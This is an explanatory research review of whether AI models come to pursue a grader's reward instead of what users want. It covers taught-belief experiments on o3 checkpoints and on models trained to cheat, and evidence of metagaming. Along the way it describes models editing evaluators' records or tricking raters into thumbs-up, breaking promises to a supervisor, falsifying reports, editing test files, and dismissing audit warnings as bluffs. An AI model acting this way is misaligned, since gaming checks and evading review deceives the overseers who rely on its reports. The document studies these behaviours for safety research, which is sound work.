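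A weaker model would still need different tricks for different stages, as examples in the appendices show. Alex might edit the record of its actions before evaluators read it, changing their judgment. It might tell evaluators to press thumbs-up as an "attention check", changing what they press but not their judgment. Or it might alter the software to save a thumbs-down as a thumbs-up, changing only the label. Cotra is unsure how often Alex would try such things in training, because people could penalize it heavily if they found out.

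Cotra also doubts that better evaluators would make Alex pursue the user's real interests. Suppose sixth graders judge how honestly Alex answers third graders, ninth graders judge how it answers sixth graders, and so on. Alex might learn always to be honest, in case someone better informed is checking. But it could work out that the developers have no evaluators above a certain level, and aim to satisfy the best ones they have. Even then, its answers would improve on every question those evaluators can judge correctly.

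### One summary, two sets of tie-breakers

In the article summary example, a model that pursues the user's preference writes the accurate summary A, and a model that pursues any later stage writes the polished summary B. A rough calculation shows how the tie-breakers could decide between these goals. Each goal starts with a weight for how easily training arrives at it. We assume that whenever two stages diverge and training acts on the difference, the weight of every goal upstream of the break halves. Carlsmith uses a similar halving to show how quickly training could overcome a strong prior.

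The numbers in these two cases are invented. In the first, a chatbot is trained briefly with careful raters. Pretraining and the effort of reasoning give the user's preference much more weight at the start. Training acts on one disagreement between preference and judgment and one between label and reward model. In the second, an agent trains for much longer and often reads about its grader, so the grader's output starts with four times the weight. Training acts on four disagreements between preference and judgment and five between label and reward model.

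| Stage pursued | Weight in the first case | Share | Weight in the second case | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preference | 64 → 16 | 53% | 64 → 0.125 | 1% |
| Rater's judgment | 16 → 8 | 27% | 16 → 0.5 | 3% |
| Press or label | 2 → 1 | 3% | 2 → 0.06 | under 1% |
| Reward model's output | 4 → 4 | 13% | 16 → 16 | 90% |
| Stored number | 1 → 1 | 3% | 1 → 1 | 6% |

In the first case, the single most likely model writes summary A. In the second, it writes B, along with any stock phrase that the reward model overrates. The disagreements account for most of the difference between the cases. If the grader's starting weight stayed at 4, its share in the second case would still be 70%. If the weight rose to 16 but the disagreements stayed as in the first case, preference and reward model would tie at 38% each.

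The goal of raising the stored number never gains weight relative to the goal of raising the reward model's output, because the two don't diverge in either case. That would change if a developer let the model access its own reward in memory during training. The table also leaves out Turner's alternative, in which a habit such as writing polished prose might start with a higher weight than any of these goals. In a narrow training program, few episodes would count against that habit.

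### Mixtures and reflection

A model may have more than one goal, and Kokotajlo describes two ways its goals could combine. In a weighted compromise, the model balances several goals at once, as a person might balance a career against giving to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues different goals in different situations. Kokotajlo gave the weighted kind a 40% chance of featuring prominently and the if-else kind an 80% chance. Larsen gave both 90%, and Lifland gave both 80%.

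An if-else model might write the accurate summary when its rules explicitly forbid false claims, and otherwise write whatever scores well. It could sincerely describe itself as following the rules. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in ordinary chat. Someone who found out which stage such a model pursues in conversation would learn little about how it behaves when it writes code.

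Mixtures of motives become harder to predict if a model starts to examine them. Oliver Habryka expects reflection to be among the main influences on powerful AI systems, and objected that the behavioral selection model doesn't cover it. Mallen has since agreed that this is an important omission and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of such systems' motives. A model that reflects could notice that it sometimes serves the user and sometimes the grader, and decide that it really cares about only one of them. Selection would shape that decision only to the extent that similar decisions had affected the model's behavior in training.

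Kokotajlo compares this to two friends who have the same values until they are asked in a philosophy class about runaway trolleys and infinite worlds. They may then disagree sharply, and either might have answered differently if they had watched a different film the night before.

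## Experiments that test which stage a model pursues

A model's ordinary work can't show which stage it pursues, because pursuing any of them mostly leads to the same behavior there. To tell the stages apart, in July 2026 Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, taught copies of a model that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. They then checked whose wishes the copies followed.

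### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The easiest way to tell a model what its grader wants is to write it in the prompt, but models often suspect a trap. One model in the study reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. It would look loyal to users even though it was pursuing the reward.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs before the test, using synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and papers from a fictional world, and the researchers train the tested model to predict them. The documents describe only what somebody prefers and never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behavior to imitate. Marks and colleagues had earlier used the technique to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then acted on those preferences.

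Most of the preferences concerned three harmless choices in Python style: whether to build a list in one compact line, called a comprehension, or step by step in a loop; whether to use single or double quotation marks; and whether code should catch errors or stop at the first one. The documents attributed these preferences to an OpenAI grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU law. The law served as a control, since it should have little influence on a coding model.

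The team first taught one preference at a time, but this failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cared only about users might copy the grader's taste because it treated that taste as evidence of what users like.

The final method teaches two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Let R_G be the share of programs with comprehensions from the copy that thinks the grader prefers them, and R_U the share from the copy that thinks users do. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

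Δ = log( R_G / (1 − R_G) ) − log( R_U / (1 − R_U) )

A positive Δ means the model favors the grader, and a negative Δ means it favors the users. A value near zero could mean that the model favors neither or that it did not recall what it learned.

The researchers use logarithms because a rate close to 0 or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 1% to 5% adds 1.65 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 54% adds only 0.16. To keep the result finite when a style never appears, they in effect add one imaginary program of each kind to the count.

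### Models with known targets

The team first tested the method on three models whose goals they had chosen, before using it on a model with an unknown goal. The three were versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and each was trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, in the test that set the grader against users, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 percentage points in how often they wrote comprehensions.

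The user-pleasing model did worse, slightly favoring the grader on three other sets of tasks when the grader disagreed with users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and this version had learned its role least well. It had still moved toward the users compared with the original. If this explanation is right, the method is more reliable for showing how training changes a model than for showing whom the model favors overall.

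All three models had also learned their targets by imitating fairly few examples. A goal that developed over a long run of reinforcement learning might respond differently to taught beliefs.

### o3 before its safety training

The main results come from four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI saved them during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, so none is the o3 that the public used. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three points of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

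The average gap in favor of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another. If the only cause were that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, these gaps should have widened too. The researchers also considered longer reasoning and several other explanations, and found none that accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but weaker and less certain on two of the other main task sets.

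Because quotation marks matter little, the team also ran a test that set honesty against finishing the task. The model needs a restricted editing tool to complete a programming assignment, but it can get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

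| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing which behavior the grader rewarded multiplied the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise by about 2 and the late checkpoint's by about 68.

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. After reading either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length. A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

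In one transcript, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which will fail unless the model uses the tool, so it makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was clear, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. Such a model might have learned only that trick. If it had instead learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards, it should also change its coding style to suit the grader, even though the documents it was taught never mention editing tests.

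On short Python tasks, the average shift toward the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The shift was also larger in the versions that cheated on most of the other tasks, though not for Kimi on the promise task. Redwood Research had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b began seeking reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with its larger increase on the Python tasks.

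This is evidence that these models had learned more than a habit of editing test files. A fixed habit would not explain why a model switches to loops when it learns that a grader favors them.

### Limits of taught beliefs

The o3 results come from a single training run, mainly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. The team usually trained one copy for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, with an earlier version of the method, the rates stayed within six percentage points of one another. Those runs shared most of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

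A model may also still treat one authority's wishes as evidence of another's. Suppose a model wants only to please users, and the documents say that the grader and EU law favor different behavior. The model may side with the grader because a grader seems a better guide to what users like than a law does. Comparisons that name users or leadership directly are therefore more informative than those with the law, but they don't cover every authority a model might care about. Højmark and colleagues mention that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

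Finally, unlike the original, the copies were trained on about 20 million tokens of invented documents, and the team assumes that this changed only the intended beliefs. The team also needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, so if a new model showed no gap, the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

### Reasoning about graders

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of what o3 wrote in its reasoning during the same part of its training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation the prompt describes, such as whether there are hidden tests when the task mentions none.

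Such reasoning became more common over the training run, both on tests of alignment and on difficult engineering tasks. Reasoning that the task might be a test of the model's alignment, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same in the test with falsified reports.

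The increase also depended on the incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and it reasoned more about being in an evaluation as training went on. This reasoning did not increase when they told the model that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, which gave it no reason to underperform.

The model also acted on these thoughts by searching its files for a grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late checkpoints each wrote about graders in about 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%.

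But a model's reasoning about a grader doesn't show what the model is pursuing. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the villainous persona that some models adopt after training on bad behavior, and successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of training. In a survey about seeking power, the model reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misaligned answers ended about where it started.

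### An even number, please

A smaller experiment followed, designed to leave as little room for interpretation as possible. The prompt asked for an even number, for example, while a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded odd ones. The late checkpoint gave the rewarded number more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, no matter how the researchers worded the instructions. This held even when they wrote the hint in brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, which the model decoded by reasoning alone.

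To test whether the model had simply mistaken the metadata for an instruction, the researchers told it increasingly plainly that they did not want it to follow the hint. It followed the hint less often but never stopped completely. Warnings of audits also had a limited effect. When told that people would read the reasoning behind every exploit, the late checkpoint sometimes concluded that nobody could review so much data and that the warning was a bluff.

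The experiment is good evidence that this checkpoint gave weight to a visible sign of reward even when it conflicted with the user's request. The evidence is limited because the task is artificial and the prompt shows the model the reward, which ordinary prompts don't do.

### What the critics see in the transcripts

One critic argues that metagaming is not a clear category, because a prompt doesn't specify which thoughts fall outside the situation it describes. A person who sets a task may well want the model to consider how they will judge the result. In the critic's main example, a transcript, the late checkpoint has to decide whether a test question is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and it tries to recall which dataset the question came from. The critic finds this reasonable, since the model was asked where the text came from and the right answer depends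 on what its author meant.

One of the researchers replied that they had included this transcript because it was hard to classify, and that others are clearer. In one of them, the instructions forbid the model to use code for a calculation. The model considers using code anyway. Although nothing in the task mentioned an inspector, it reasons that whoever inspects the conversation would see the code, and it decides to obey.

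The critic's other objection comes from daily use. In discussions of software design, a recent model doesn't seem to look for a hidden answer key, and its faults look to the critic like reflexes. Claude Fable 5, for example, keeps some verbal habits even after agreeing that they annoy the user. If it were trying to please the user, or a judge who cared about the user's reaction, it would drop them.

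OpenAI's own figures also indicate that open metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The samples came from recent traffic, so probably not from o3, and the figures cover only reasoning that a model wrote down and a monitor flagged.

The critic accepts the experiments with taught beliefs but suggests that models pursue the score mainly in situations that look graded. The evidence is informal. When the critic gave a model a task with a visible score to raise, the model found ways to raise it without serving the task's purpose. When the critic presented the same criteria as guidance, without the score, the model used good judgment. Other readers reply that people who give models long, unsupervised tasks regularly see them cheat, and that cheating may depend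 instead on how often someone checks in. Developers could test both ideas by giving a model the same task with and without a score, and with frequent or rare check-ins.

### Awareness that stays unwritten

Researchers have also looked beyond models' written reasoning for signs that they are aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite several findings from the system cards that Anthropic published with its models in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

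The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that simple classifiers could predict from the model's internal activity whether a training environment was easy or hard to hack. The difference in activity between the two kinds of environment grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activity away from the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

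The last result shows that the representation affected behavior, which a classifier alone can't show, but it doesn't prove that the model was pursuing reward. A network's representation of what a grader will check probably overlaps with its representation of what the task requires. Suppressing one could therefore damage the other and lower the model's score, even if the model was only pursuing success at the task.

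A model's written reasoning can stop mentioning something that still affects its behavior. One possible cause is training that penalizes what the model writes there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that such training may make the model better at avoiding detection.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), their written reasoning, more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood Research says OpenAI has apparently avoided this. If so, when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention graders, that is weaker evidence that the model isn't thinking about them for Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's.

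Even for OpenAI's models, a drop in written metagaming after safety training is hard to interpret. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasons down. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, and in the test where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

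A model's written reasoning may also show no plan because the model had none. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, examined models that misreport their own work. Their reasoning often contains nothing more suspicious than a remark that it is time to summarize. This could come from a habit of writing confident summaries or from an intention to deceive that the models don't write down. Across many models, those that cheated more on long tasks were also more likely to invent answers to impossible questions, which is weak evidence for a general tendency to bluff.

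### The grader's verdict or the stored number

The experiments with taught beliefs distinguish a model that pursues what users or developers want from one that pursues what the grader rewards, but they do not distinguish between the later stages. When the documents describe a grader that gives higher scores to comprehensions, a model that wants the grader's approval and a model that wants a large number in the training computer's memory both write comprehensions. Both would also break the promise to the supervisor.

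The model's written reasoning doesn't help much in identifying which stage it pursues. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In one transcript it speculates that the scoring may depend on certain keywords or on another language model's judgment of how believable the answer is. This reasoning is clearly about what a grader would accept, but a model pursuing the stored number could reason the same way, because in an intact chain that number follows from the grader's judgment.

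Teaching a model beliefs through documents could separate the later stages if the documents described a disagreement between them. Suppose one copy of a model is taught that its grader scores loops higher than comprehensions, but that a lasting fault in the training code stores a higher reward for comprehensions. Another copy is taught the reverse. In both cases, a model that pursues the grader's verdict would write in the style it believes the grader scores higher, while one that pursues the stored number would write in the style it believes the fault rewards. Unlike the tampering experiments, this test would not require giving the model access to its reward.

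The table gives such a contrast for each pair of neighboring stages, including the written specification that rubrics and tests add. Each row gives the story one copy would learn, and the other copy would learn the same story with loops and comprehensions swapped.

| Stages to separate | What one copy learns |
|---|---|
| Actual preference and rater's judgment | Loops serve users better, but raters mistakenly think comprehensions do |
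| Rater's judgment and press or label | Raters think loops are better, but a confusing page layout makes them click on comprehensions |
| Press or label and reward model's output | The labels favor loops, but the reward model has wrongly learned to score comprehensions higher |
| Written specification and grader's output | The rubric asks for loops, but the grader gives more credit for comprehensions |
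| Grader's output and stored number | The grader scores loops higher, but a fault stores a higher reward for comprehensions |

In each row, a model pursuing a stage before the break would write loops, and one pursuing a stage after it would write comprehensions. No single contrast identifies the stage, but several together could, as with the cut links considered earlier.

Such tests would be harder than the existing ones. Neighboring stages are more alike than a grader and a law, so a model would more easily carry beliefs about one over to the other. A model might also expect the developers to fix the fault. A model that uses "grade" and "reward" as synonyms may not consistently pursue one over the other, in which case the gap would be near zero however well the documents worked. Researchers would first have to train models to pursue each stage, as the July study did for its three authorities,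 and check that the method could distinguish these models.

### An honest offer

Mallen has proposed an honest test, which doesn't require giving the model false beliefs. The developers offer the model real control of its own reward. For the choice to be informative, the model should have to leave the user's task unfinished to take the reward, as in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer.

A model that wants reward only on the current episode should accept. A schemer, or a model that seeks deployment influence, should refuse if it expects that accepting would get it replaced. A model that pursues the user's preference should also refuse and finish the task.

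The model may not believe the offer. Developers often test models with invented situations, and the late o3 checkpoint sometimes dismissed even a plain warning of human review as a bluff. A reward-seeker that suspects a test would refuse the offer, because it would expect the real reward to go to models that refuse. Refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't pursue reward.

Acceptance is more informative but not conclusive. One reader thought the even-number experiment was a genuine test that the late checkpoint had failed, because a schemer would not have exposed itself for so little. One of the researchers disagreed, arguing that the model had not yet been trained to appear aligned, so it had little reason to think that grabbing a reward would count against it. A model with longer-term aims might have acted the same way because pursuing reward had always worked.

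Developers could make the offer more credible by keeping their word over many trials and showing the model the records. But if training is on, each accepted offer strengthens the model's habit of accepting. If training is off, no weight update will use the number, so the developers deliver only part of what they offered. They could avoid both problems by leaving training on for a copy of the model and deleting the copy after its first choice.

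Developers could also separate the last two stages with an offer the model believes. The model would choose between a passing verdict from the grader with a stored reward of 0 and a failing verdict with a stored reward of 1.
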